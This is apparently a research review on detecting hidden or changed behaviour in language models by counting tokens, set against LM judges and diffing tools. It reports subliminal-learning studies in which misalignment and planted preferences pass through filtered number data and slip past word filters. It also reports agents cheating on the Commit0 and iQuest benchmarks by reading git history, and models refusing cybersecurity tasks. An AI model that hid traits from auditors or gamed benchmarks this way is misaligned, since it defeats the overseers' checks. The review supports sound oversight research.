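*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find these under-trained tokens. A model stores a list of numbers for each token and adjusts it during training. If a token rarely appears in the training data, its numbers stay close to those of tokens that never appear, or shrink towards zero. Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by these signs and tested the most suspicious 2% with repetitive prompts that would make a model repeat almost any normal token. They confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below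 1%.

Confirmed cases typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. A test of every token in one open model found 191 cases, 175 of which were in the 2% shortlist. A mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's seems to matter. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was trained on the same data as the model, had only 10 confirmed cases, while GPT-J, which borrowed GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200.

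*LLMs appear to universally learn a feature in their embeddings* found a related pattern in 20 models. One direction in the stored numbers closely tracks how common each token was in training, and the tokens at its rare end largely match known problem tokens. Either method lets an auditor with access to a model's internals list suspect tokens in advance.

An under-trained token in a prompt can fill a reply with strange words, which show up in a word count. It can also look like a backdoor, since one string sets off odd behaviour. A simple test is to write the same string without its leading space, or with a hyphen in the middle, so that the tokenizer splits it differently. If the odd behaviour stops, the token is the likely cause. The behaviour would be more likely to continue if it came from a backdoor that responds to the word's meaning or spelling, though a backdoor tied to the exact string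 might also stop working.

### The odd spaces in o3's text

In April 2025, Rumi Technologies reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often put narrow no-break spaces in longer texts such as essays. These look like ordinary spaces but have a different character code. Rumi took them for a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies AI text. Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks* reports that OpenAI replied they were unintentional, "a quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning".

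Aragon Research was sceptical because the placement looked systematic, but training can produce systematic habits that nobody intended, as the goblins showed. Commenters in *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text* (2025) noticed that the spaces appeared in places such as "$8.7 billion" and "FY 2025", where a careful typesetter would use one to stop a line from breaking. That placement fits OpenAI's explanation better than it fits a watermark, particularly since anyone could remove the characters with find-and-replace. OpenAI has not shown which part of the training caused the habit.

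The watermark that Anthropic announced in August 2026 works very differently. When several words would do equally well, it chooses between them using a secret key and the preceding words instead of the usual random number. The method adds no hidden characters and favours no particular word overall, so a word count would not reveal it. OpenAI covered its own text watermarking in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* in October 2026, about eighteen months after the odd spaces appeared.

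### Prompts, users and settings

A count can also change because of how people use a model. *Small-but-happy-win* (Chauhan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT users have been able to ban em dashes in their custom instructions since GPT-5.1. If more users do so, the total falls while the model's default habit stays the same. In Boggia's Italian tests, a one-line instruction cut "not X, but Y" corrections by between half and nearly three-quarters. A developer can add such a line to a system prompt without telling anyone. A change in the mix of users or topics can have just as large an effect. Many counted uses are also relevant to the topic, as most of OpenAI's "frog" mentions were.

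Quoted text is an easily overlooked source of false alarms. Anthropic points out that when Claude proofreads a document, nearly all the words in its reply are the user's. If a program counts every word in a reply as the model's, a rise in proofreading requests could look like a change in the model's vocabulary. Excluding words that appear in the prompt removes most of these false alarms, but it also hides some real cases, such as a model that keeps bringing up goblins after a user mentions them in passing.

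Sampling settings can change word rates without any change to the model. Temperature T works by raising each candidate token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model has to choose between "problem", with a probability of 90%, and "goblin", with 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "goblin" becomes

0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.2%

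so an engineer who lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would appear to have removed most of the goblins. A habit that was already the model's first choice would become even more common.

### A check for each kind of false alarm

Most of these checks need only the transcripts or a few new replies, so an auditor can run them before asking anyone to search training records.

| Possible cause | Check that exposes it |
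|---|---|
| Chance | Count the word again in fresh transcripts |
| House style | Replace the word with a synonym and see whether the advice or action changes |
| Topic | Give both models the same prompts and read a sample of the hits |
| Quoted text | Leave out words that already appear in the prompt or in tool results |
| Boilerplate, such as datelines | Remove passages that recur in every document, then recount |
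| Search pattern with uneven errors | Check a sample of hits by hand in both texts |
| Outdated list of markers | Run a new vocabulary scan on the current version |
| Drifting human baseline | Repeat the comparison with text from before November 2022 |
| System prompt or custom instructions | Generate replies with the instruction removed |
| Change in the mix of users | Compare rates within each group of users |
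| Sampling settings | Generate both sets of replies at the same temperature |
| Capitals and leading spaces | Join the tokens into text and count lower-case words |
| New tokenizer | Use rates per million words for both versions |
| Symbols in several tokens | Join all the tokens first, then count whole characters |
| Variants of a dash or space | List each character code and its spacing separately |
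| Under-trained token in the prompt | Respell the string so that it splits differently, and run the prompt again |

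## Whether planted preferences show in token counts

A count can also miss a behaviour the model has. Researchers have studied this by having test models with a planted preference write text in which they cannot mention it.

### Owls in number sequences

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt saying that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. This "teacher" then continued 30,000 short number sequences. A filter removed replies in the wrong format, between 23% and 38% of the total depending on the teacher, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest. Those replies could contain only 16 characters, made up of digits, whitespace and basic punctuation.

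They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on the 10,000 replies and asked it, in 50 wordings, to name its favourite animal. It chose the owl 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. The researchers call this subliminal learning, meaning that a student acquires a trait from data that has no meaningful connection with that trait.

Students trained on numbers from an unprompted GPT-4.1 nano showed no comparable shift, so training on numbers alone is not the cause. Students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for other animals did not choose owls more often either.

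More worrying traits can spread in the same way. One teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Its student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of the control teachers. The researchers had already discarded every reply containing any of 34 numbers with dark associations, such as 666 and 187. This filter, the numerical version of a named-word search, did not remove the signal.

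A theorem in the same paper helps to explain why the data need not mean anything. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that the teacher takes one very small training step, Δθ_T. If the student then takes a small step, Δθ_S, towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any data at all, then

Δθ_S · Δθ_T ≥ 0

so the student never moves against the teacher's change, and will usually move partly along with it. The real experiments take many steps and use sampled text instead of full probabilities, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. It also gives no indication of how visible the teacher's change is in the data.

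Cloud and colleagues looked for the planted preference in the data by reading the most frequent outputs, prompting a model to classify the data, and putting examples, up to the entire dataset, into a model's prompt to see whether its preference changed. None of these methods reliably revealed the planted preference. But people and models reading numbers are poor at noticing that one number is slightly too common, and counting is a good way to detect this.

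### Two tests of number frequencies

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a model that anyone can download. They plotted how often each number appeared in 30,000 replies from a teacher model with a planted preference for pandas, and compared this with a control dataset. The same numbers, mostly ones with consecutive digits such as 123 and 678, were far more common than others in both datasets. An auditor who had compared the panda data with an even spread of numbers would have found many extreme outliers unrelated to pandas.

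They also trained a logistic-regression probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds of sequence apart. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.53, which means that in about 53% of random pairs of one panda sequence and one control sequence, it scored the panda sequence as more panda-like. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe would reach 1. The researchers concluded that no specific number gives rise to the preference.

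Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used teachers built from Pythia-160M, a very small open model, and counted how often each number came first in a teacher's replies. They then took number sequences from the original model, which had no planted preference, and replaced every number with a random draw from the teacher's frequencies. The new sequences kept only those frequencies from the teacher, and had no meaningful order or link to their prompts.

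Students still acquired the preference. With dogs, for example, the average probability of answering "dog" was 1.1% after training on control sequences, 73.0% after the teacher's real sequences and 45.9% after the synthetic ones. The share of the transfer that survived is therefore

(45.9 − 1.1) / (73.0 − 1.1) ≈ 62%

This share ranged from 40% to 92% across four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M. It was only 5% to 36% in four versions of the larger OLMo-1B with a preference for elephants.

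The transfer depended on which numbers were common. In six comparisons, Tang and colleagues kept the shape of the teacher's distribution but reassigned the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits. For example, if 417 had been very common, another three-digit number now was. The transfer shrank in all six comparisons and fell nearly to the control level in five. So in these Pythia models, a table of number counts contains much of what the student learns from.

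### Do the results conflict?

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Van der Weijden and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B, trained to follow instructions | Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, with no such training |
| How they planted the preference | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
| Length of the teacher's replies | Up to ten numbers | About one number in the main Pythia comparisons |
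| Question | Can a probe label a single sequence? | Can frequencies from a whole dataset change a student? |
| Result | AUC of 0.53 | 40–92% of the transfer survives in Pythia, 5–36% in OLMo |

The Pythia teachers in the main comparisons wrote an average of only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per reply, so the synthetic sequences had hardly any order to lose. They also had about ten numbers each, which gave the student many more samples of the numbers the teacher favoured. When Tang and colleagues cut each synthetic sequence to a single number, the surviving share for dogs fell from 62% to 29%. Among teachers that wrote between 1.5 and 5 numbers per reply, the surviving share averaged 11% even with the full-length synthetic sequences.

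This brings Pythia closer to earlier findings. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers in GPT-4.1 nano's data, the transfer became much weaker, even though shuffling leaves every count unchanged. The OLMo teachers, however, mostly wrote one number per reply too, and their number frequencies still carried little of the signal. A reply with only one number has no internal order, so the rest of the signal was probably in the pairing of prompts and numbers, which a table of totals does not record.

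The short replies also show how a detector can succeed for the wrong reason. To plant the preference, Tang and colleagues trained the teachers on examples in which an end-of-text marker immediately followed an animal's name. The teachers seem to have learned to stop early in general, so length alone was enough to distinguish most of their replies from the control replies. A probe that relied on length would have an excellent AUC without using any information about dogs.

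### What an AUC of 0.53 can hide

An AUC describes single sequences, while a student learns from thousands. If the probe's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the distance between the two group averages, measured in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.53 corresponds to a d of about 0.107. The two curves overlap almost completely, and even the best cut-off would label only about 52% of sequences correctly.

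Averaging changes this. The average score of n independent sequences has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations, so the distance between the groups, in standard errors, is d√n. For 1,000 sequences this is

0.107 × √1,000 ≈ 3.4

which is hard to put down to chance. The figure assumes that the auditor has a much larger control set and so knows the control average almost exactly. If both averages come from 1,000 sequences, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors. With 10,000 on each side, the size of the datasets that the students learned from, it is about 7.5.

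All of this depends on 0.53 being a real effect, because averaging over more sequences doesn't help if the probe's true score is 0.50. If the probe's test used 200 sequences of each kind, 0.53 would be only one standard error above chance. With 6,000 of each, it would be nearly six standard errors above.

The near-chance AUC does not rule out a difference in number frequencies, so the evidence does not establish that no specific number is responsible. But a count of individual numbers could easily miss such a difference. Suppose the preference raises one number's share from 0.10% to 0.13%. In 10,000 replies of ten numbers each, that number would appear about 130 times instead of 100. That gives a z of about 2.0, while the threshold for a scan of 1,000 possible numbers is about 4.1. If the preference shifts hundreds of numbers slightly, a test that combines the evidence from all of them may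 detect it even when no single count does.

Repetition further weakens the count as evidence. In one example from Hadley and Gultepe's *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), a Gemma model with a preference for owls received five numbers and was supposed to continue the list. It replied with the same five numbers, each used twice, so the ten numbers in its reply are mostly evidence about the prompt.

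### Detecting a difference is not naming a preference

Suppose the averages differ by 3.4 standard errors. The auditor knows that different processes produced the two datasets. A planted preference for pandas would explain that, but so would a different temperature, a new version of the model or a harmless change to its system prompt.

When a model over-uses an ordinary word, the word's meaning often suggests what else to look for. "Goblin", for example, led OpenAI to other creature words. If a model over-uses 417, the number gives no similar clue, because its link to an animal exists only inside that particular model. Hadley and Gultepe suspect that the link is close to random. If so, even models with similar preferences, such as one for lions and one for tigers, may over-use quite different numbers.

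To name the preference, an auditor needs to know which numbers are associated with which preference. Zur, Loftus and colleagues compiled such a list for several animals in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. For each animal, they told a model to love that animal, asked for its favourite animal, and noted which numbers became more probable as an answer, though the model would still almost never give one. They then checked whether those numbers were more common in the dataset from the teacher model with that preference than in the datasets for other animals.

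The pattern held for most animals and often identified the right dataset, but it failed for some, including elephants. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities and a list of candidate preferences. If the teacher prefers a political party and the list contains only animals, the best match will still be an animal.

Training a student on a dataset is a more direct way to find out what the dataset teaches. In experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for a student trained on control numbers. No count of the numbers themselves gives nearly as clear a result.

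This approach works only if the auditor asks about politicians and the student is similar enough to the teacher, so a student that shows no preference may just be too different from the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer only between models with the same or closely matched starting weights. Tang and colleagues later found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, compared with 19% when both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed.

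### Entangled tokens or divergence tokens

How well a count can work depends partly on how the preference gets into the numbers, and researchers disagree about that.

Zur and colleagues propose that some tokens are entangled. A language model computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from an internal vector with only a few thousand entries, so the tokens can't all have completely separate directions. Raising the score of "owl" therefore also raises the scores of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". On this account, a teacher model with a preference for owls writes "087" slightly too often. The student learns to make "087" more likely, which also makes "owl" more likely.

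Their most striking evidence comes from prompting alone, without training. When they told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Prompts of this kind worked for 12 of 18 animals. The researchers also tried to block the transfer by letting the teacher choose only tokens with a probability of at least 5%, which should exclude most entangled numbers. GPT-4.1 nano students then chose owls about 28% of the time, down from 60%. Cloud and colleagues found a rate of 12% before training, so the restriction removed about two-thirds of the increase. Either something else accounts for the rest, or some entangled tokens are more probable than expected.

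Counting makes sense if entanglement is the main mechanism, because particular numbers should then be too common throughout the data. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, argue that entanglement isn't necessary for preferences to transfer. They trace the transfer to divergence tokens, the rare places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have predicted different tokens. Excluding these tokens from the student's training removed most of the transfer. Even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

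Token counts can miss divergence tokens. In an invented example, the owl teacher writes 4 after one prompt and 7 after another, while a lion teacher would write 7 after the first and 4 after the second. Both datasets contain one 4 and one 7, so their counts are the same. A student can still learn from the difference because it sees each number together with its prompt. An auditor who has only the data cannot find the divergence tokens, because that requires running teachers with other preferences on the same text.

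The two accounts overlap. An entangled number would often also be a divergence token, since a teacher with another preference would be less likely to write it. Identifying divergence tokens locates the signal but doesn't fully explain why the teachers differ there. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that entanglement contributes to the transfer of a preference through number sequences but is not the main cause.

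### Are the entanglement effects inflated?

In *The Owl Was Never in the Data*, Chauhan (2025) extended the prompting test to 56 animals and found that the effect varied widely between them. Telling a model to love the matching number multiplied the probability of "hamster" by 3,363 but cut that of "dog" to a tenth. Chauhan attributes most of this variation to frequency bias. A model hardly ever names the hamster as its favourite animal, so a tiny absolute increase in probability gives a huge ratio, as with the rare words in the Senate speeches.

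The criticism is sound apart from its headline figure. Chauhan writes that frequency bias explains 78% of the variance in the effects, but the whole statistical model, with five factors, explains only 73%. The 78% appears to be a regression coefficient of −0.783 read as a percentage. If the factors were independent, a coefficient of that size would correspond to about 61% of the variance. Frequency bias also cannot explain away the strongest cases, since a rise from 1% to 90% is large by any measure.

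Chauhan also found that the prompting effect was mostly absent before instruction training. For 16 of the 20 animals tested, it appeared only in the instruction-trained version of the model. Yet the Pythia and OLMo models acquired preferences from numbers without any instruction training. The prompting effect and the transfer through training may therefore be partly separate, so the prompting results are weaker evidence about training.

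Results from a larger model add to the doubts. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) measured how well the similarity between an animal's output vector and a number's predicts the effect of prompting with that number. The average correlation was 0.19 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter version, so the fixed geometry that Zur and colleagues emphasise seems to matter less in the larger model.

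Velmurugan also tested two small Qwen models that split numbers into single digits, so "087" is three tokens. When the scoring counted all the digits, the positive link between animals and numbers did not appear. Averaging the scores per token produced a positive correlation of 0.10 in one model and 0.23 in the other, but this came entirely from differences between one-, two- and three-digit numbers and disappeared after a correction for length. This is another case of the tokenizer problem from the previous section. It also complicates the account by Zur and colleagues, because the Qwen2.5 model they used splits numbers in the same way.

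Entangled tokens probably help carry preferences in some models, particularly those that represent a three-digit number as one token, but they are a poor basis for a general detector.

### Looking inside the model instead

An auditor with access to a model's internals can look there for signs of a planted preference. Hadley and Gultepe ran 512 sequences from an animal-loving teacher and 512 control sequences through the original, untrained model, compared its average internal activity on the two sets, and found no trace of the animal.

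They had more success with gradients, which show how training on the data would push the model. In some experiments, they had planted the preference by adding a fixed "steering vector" to the teacher's internal activity while it wrote. The gradients from those datasets pointed slightly in the direction of the right vector, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama. When the preference came from a system prompt, as in the original experiment, they found nothing in the gradients. Even in the successful cases, the researchers already had the correct vectors to compare with, and they doubt they could have identified the animals without them.

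Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, tackle the harder problem of an unknown preference. Their method requires several datasets on different tasks from one suspect teacher. The auditor trains a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset and records how its weights change. Each change Δ mixes skills, which differ from task to task, with the teacher's preference, which should be much the same every time. The method looks for whatever is most consistent:

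û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change, and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Roughly, the formula divides the average movement in each direction by its variance. In an invented example, a skill moves the weights by 10 on average with a variance of 100, so the formula gives 0.1. A preference moves them by only 2, but with a variance of 0.04, so the formula gives 50.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with animal preferences and ten tasks, including number sequences, code, lists of minerals and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine tasks and subtracted it from the weight change. Subtracting the right amount removed the preference and left performance on the task intact.

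Subtracting several times too much made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about capital cities. Its performance on the task had collapsed by then, and with a still larger subtraction it wrote nonsense. Even so, an auditor who counted the words in those unrelated answers should be able to spot the animal without having to guess it first.

This is the most promising of the detection methods because it can identify a preference that nobody listed in advance. But the formula returns a direction even when the teacher has no hidden preference, so someone still has to check what the direction does. The test also suited the method, which looks for consistency, because the teacher had the same system prompt for every task. The method could miss a preference that appears only under certain conditions. An auditor who has only a single dataset of unknown origin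 can't use it.

### What numbers cannot show about prose

Number sequences are an unusually hard test for token counting. A model with a preference for owls can write "owl" in prose, but a numbers-only format rules out this most obvious clue.

Tang and colleagues provide some evidence that planted preferences show in token counts. In a separate experiment, Pythia students learned to match a biased teacher's probabilities while writing their own continuations of ordinary web text and other documents. A filter excluded any continuation that mentioned an animal. It removed about 25% of these students' continuations, mostly because they named the target animal or used a word associated with it, compared with about 4% for control students. A word count would have revealed the preference within a few hundred continuations.

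The code experiments by Cloud and colleagues give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Their filter first removed the 2.5% to 5.4% of programs that contained the name of the teacher's favourite. But it also matched names inside longer words, such as "owl" in "knowledge". Without the rate for an unprompted teacher, nobody can tell how many of these programs actually mentioned the favourite.

These are easy cases, because each preference has a name and the models had no reason to hide it. No single word reveals a tendency to flatter users or cheat on tests. Traits can also spread through training data after developers filter out the obvious words. Cloud and colleagues showed this with written reasoning about school mathematics. They kept only solutions with correct answers and no visible sign of misalignment, yet about 8% of the student model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned.

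Prose also makes the comparison harder, because a change of topic or style can shift the counts of many words by more than a faint preference would. The number experiments ruled out such changes. A fairer test for prose would give the same everyday prompts to a model with a planted preference and to an unmodified copy. Researchers would remove every reply that mentions the preference, then check in fresh replies whether the counts of the remaining words still differ.

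## Comparison with language-model judges and classifiers

A search for "cannot" flags both an agent that refuses a task and one that writes "I cannot find the file". A language-model judge processes the whole passage and can usually distinguish the two cases. But judges cost far more to run than word counts and also make mistakes, so auditors often use both methods together.

### Pattern scanners and language-model scanners

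The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source program for searching transcripts. Its pattern scanner counts matches for any phrase an auditor supplies and shows up to 50 characters of text on either side of each match. By default it also matches parts of words, so a search for "hell" finds "shell", which is common in coding transcripts. The example profanity search in Meridian Labs' *Grep Scanner* guide therefore matches only whole words.

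The language-model scanner sends a model a transcript and a question, such as whether the agent refused the task, and returns an answer with an explanation. According to Meridian Labs' *Examples*, the pattern scanner is much cheaper but produces more false positives, and an auditor can run it first and pass its results to the language model. The company also advises using patterns alone where they are sufficient, such as for finding an error message with fixed wording like "command not found".

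After their phrase search missed many refusals, Dubois and colleagues built a language-model scanner that sorts transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They compared its labels for 400 transcripts with a researcher's. In detecting whether the agent refused at all, the scanner had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.998, which corresponds to about one mistake. But refusals are relatively easy to label, so judges are unlikely to do this well on subtler behaviour.

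### What phrase counts found in 6,390 transcripts

In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, UK AISI studied nine models from two unnamed developers. Each model attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. The researchers read some of the failed attempts, noticed refusals among them, and then chose phrases to count.

The sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" appeared in 30% of the transcripts from the model B4 and 10% of those from the model B5. A usage policy warning appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts. Transcript length also exposed B4's refusals. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variations on one refusal. B4 mostly typed these refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Without this check, its low score could have been mistaken for a lack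 of skill.

Phrase counts worked well here because the model repeated a stock sentence. Other models were less direct about giving up, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 check individual messages for statements equivalent to "The task can't be solved with the information provided". On ten unsolved tasks, three models made this kind of statement, or told the user what to do instead, in 20–60% of their messages. GPT-4.1 also confirmed a suspicion that one model, A1, was unusually emotional, finding idiomatic or emotional language in about 30% of its messages. One message in which A1 announced that it was giving up began "My dearest friend".

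Checking 90 transcripts for one statement cost about £30, or 33p each. At that price, checking all 6,390 would cost about £2,100 per statement, but this estimate is too high because the 90 were all long, failed attempts. A phrase search of the whole collection costs almost nothing. The researchers only spot-checked GPT-4.1's labels and acknowledge that statistical validation would have been better.

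### Checking a scanner against people

Dubois and colleagues recommend comparing every scanner with human labels. The labelled sample should include successful and failed runs, borderline cases, and every category the scanner can return. Labellers should not see the scanner's results. If the scanner reports only what it detects, someone also has to read a sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

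UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* adds that one person can label objective questions, such as whether code is valid, but subjective ones, such as whether a reply is harmful, may need several people. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes scanner design and validation as a loop. Changing the model behind a scanner restarts the loop, because a new model may interpret the same instructions differently.

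Dubois and colleagues also recommend running phrase searches and judges in parallel, then reading the transcripts on which they disagree. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, shows why this is useful. Its judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, read the models' reasoning and labelled any suspicion that the task was a test. A keyword search then showed that the judge's prompt sometimes let through tentative remarks such as "this could be a test".

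With a revised prompt, the same judge found suspicion in 353 of 2,326 episodes, up from 299. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found it in 365 with the same revised prompt. Rewording the question therefore changed the total more than switching judges did. A word search, which takes little compute, exposed the problem.

### The cost of a two-stage search

A word filter can save a lot of money by selecting which transcripts a judge reads. In an invented example, 200 of 100,000 transcripts contain some bad behaviour. The filter sends 2% of the transcripts to the judge, including 120 of the 200 bad ones. The judge flags 90% of the bad transcripts it reads and 5% of the others.

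| | Judge reads everything | Word filter, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts the judge reads | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost at 33p each | £33,000 | £660 |
| Bad transcripts found | 180 of 200 | 108 of 200 |
| False alarms | 4,990 | 94 |
| Precision | 3.5% | 53% |

The filter cuts the number of judge calls fiftyfold, but it also limits what the judge can find. The recall of the whole chain is

recall of filter × recall of judge on what passes = 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

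Even a perfect judge could not raise this above 60%, because it would never read the other 80 bad transcripts.

The improvement in precision is probably overstated, because the calculation assumes that the judge is equally likely to misread any innocent transcript. A transcript full of suspicious words, such as a record of an authorised security exercise, may mislead both the filter and the judge.

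*DELM* (2025), a toolkit for extracting information from documents, helps users choose keywords. It repeatedly adds the word that most improves recall on labelled examples and estimates the cost of using each longer list, so the user can weigh recall against cost. The toolkit's test case was finding commodity prices in calls with investors, where the vocabulary is fairly predictable. An auditor looking for misconduct may have few labelled examples, and the next case of misconduct may involve different words.

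The filter can also be a cheap language model, which can recognise paraphrases that a keyword list misses. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) describes systems in which a cheap model handles some records and an expensive one handles the rest, with a statistical guarantee on a quality target such as recall. The guarantee covers only agreement with the expensive model, so if that model misses a kind of deception, the combined system can miss it too and still meet its target.

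### Estimating what the filter missed

An auditor cannot tell from the flagged transcripts how many bad ones the filter missed, because the flagged transcripts all contain a word on the list. To estimate that number, the auditor needs a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

In the invented example, the 98,000 unflagged transcripts include 80 bad ones, or one in 1,225. A random sample of 1,000 would contain no bad transcripts about 44% of the time. Finding none would be weak evidence that the filter misses few cases, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000 (the usual 95% limit is 3 divided by the sample size). At that rate, the filter would have missed 294 bad transcripts, and its recall would be 120 / (120 + 294), or 29%.

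A sample of 10,000 transcripts would contain about eight bad ones. Finding eight would imply, allowing for chance, between 34 and 154 missed cases in total and a recall between 44% and 78%. The sample is five times as large as the set of flagged transcripts, so measuring the filter's recall even roughly would take more work than the search itself. If a language-model judge read the sample, people would also have to check about 500 false alarms.

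An auditor can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where misses seem likely, such as in long failed runs, and then weighting the results to correct for this. The sample should still include some other runs, because the filter may be missing a kind of behaviour that nobody expected.

### Comparing two models' replies

Auditors who have no specific question to give a judge and no phrase to search for can still compare two sets of text and look for any systematic difference. A vocabulary scan does this with words. Several recent projects use language models to look for unexpected behaviour, but none of the four described here includes a plain word count among its main comparisons, so their results don't show how much better these methods are than counting.

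Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods of model diffing, which means finding systematic differences between models. Both start with two models' replies to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In one, a language model describes how each pair of replies differs, and a program groups similar descriptions. A language model then summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables".

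The other method gives all the replies to a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the reader's internal activity into many features. It then looks for features that are active more often on one model's replies. This resembles a vocabulary scan that counts features instead of words. The method doesn't require access to the internals of the models being compared, so it also works on commercial models.

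To test the hypotheses, a language-model judge read replies to 500 new prompts:

frequency = pairs where the behaviour appears / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where the predicted model shows it more / pairs where the behaviour appears

The two methods had similar scores. On a test model trained to give risky financial advice, both produced the hypothesis that the model gives harmful advice, which had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 pairs). Only the method that describes pairs of replies detected that the test model's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, which a simple length count would also have shown.

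Both methods also found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. The feature-based method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, which form tables in markdown. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the change, measuring a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% of replies. With 1,000 replies from each version, that would be about 7 replies against 139, a z of 7.7. A vocabulary scan that included punctuation should therefore have detected the change too, though someone would have had to work out that the vertical bars meant tables.

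Neither method found the hidden behaviour of a test model trained to assume that its user was female, because the assumption almost never showed in its replies to these prompts. A word count of the same replies would presumably have missed it too. The evaluation also relies heavily on language models to judge the hypotheses and rate how interesting they are, and it cannot count real differences that both methods missed.

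### Comparing agents' actions

In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) compare agents' actions across groups of runs. A language model summarises each action in words that fit any task, such as "run the test suite". A program then maps the summaries as points, with similar actions close together, and highlights areas where one group has more points than the others. A person then reads examples from those areas and decides whether anything is wrong. Zhong and colleagues call this unsupervised monitoring, because nobody has to define misbehaviour in advance.

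The method revealed a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a project. The original code was still in the project's version history, and some agents copied it from there. After the maintainers removed the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

The researchers measured how many actions a person would have to read before finding the first confirmed case of cheating. They took this measurement on Commit0 and two other collections where the cheating was already known.

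| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Full method without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Standard outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full method needed 6 to 23 times fewer actions than random reading. The results without summaries suggest that raw text is hard to analyse with word counts, because it contains many task-specific names and terms that can obscure similarities in what agents are doing.

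A count of commands might still have done well on the iQuest runs, where the agent used the command "git log" to look up future fixes. The command made up 79 of the agent's 4,006 actions, and a comparison with other agents' runs could have flagged it as over-used. The researchers used strict text patterns to identify the confirmed cases for their scoring, so a text search can find this kind of cheating once someone knows about it.

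Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, did worse on one of these actions, the use of "git log". It described this as "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report that explained the exploit. But describing cheating to a judge does not always help. When the researchers added six examples to the judges' prompts, the AUC of GPT-4.1 rose from 0.679 to 0.712, but that of the stronger GPT-5.4-mini fell from 0.967 to 0.926.

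### Letting the search choose its prompts

Fixed prompts may never trigger a behaviour, so Google DeepMind's interpretability team built "diffing agents" that write their own prompts, compare replies from two models, and follow up on anything unusual. Each agent had at most ten turns, and the team ran 50 agents on each pair of models.

Some of the differences they found would also show up in a word count. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite often followed its code with the heading "Key improvements and explanations:". Gemini 3 Flash, when asked for a story about a "brave" member of some profession, kept naming its hero "Elias Thorne". But that name might rarely appear in replies to everyday prompts, because few users ask for such stories. The agent's advantage is that it can find the kind of prompt that brings out a habit. A simple count can then measure how often the habit appears.

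The team ran two useful controls. Agents rarely reported a difference when both models were identical. In tests with subtle planted changes, such as different indentation in Python code, comparing two models almost always worked better than auditing one alone. The team did not include a word count as a control, which would have needed less compute. The agents also failed to find the hidden assumption about the user's gender in the test model on which Kempf and colleagues' methods had also failed.

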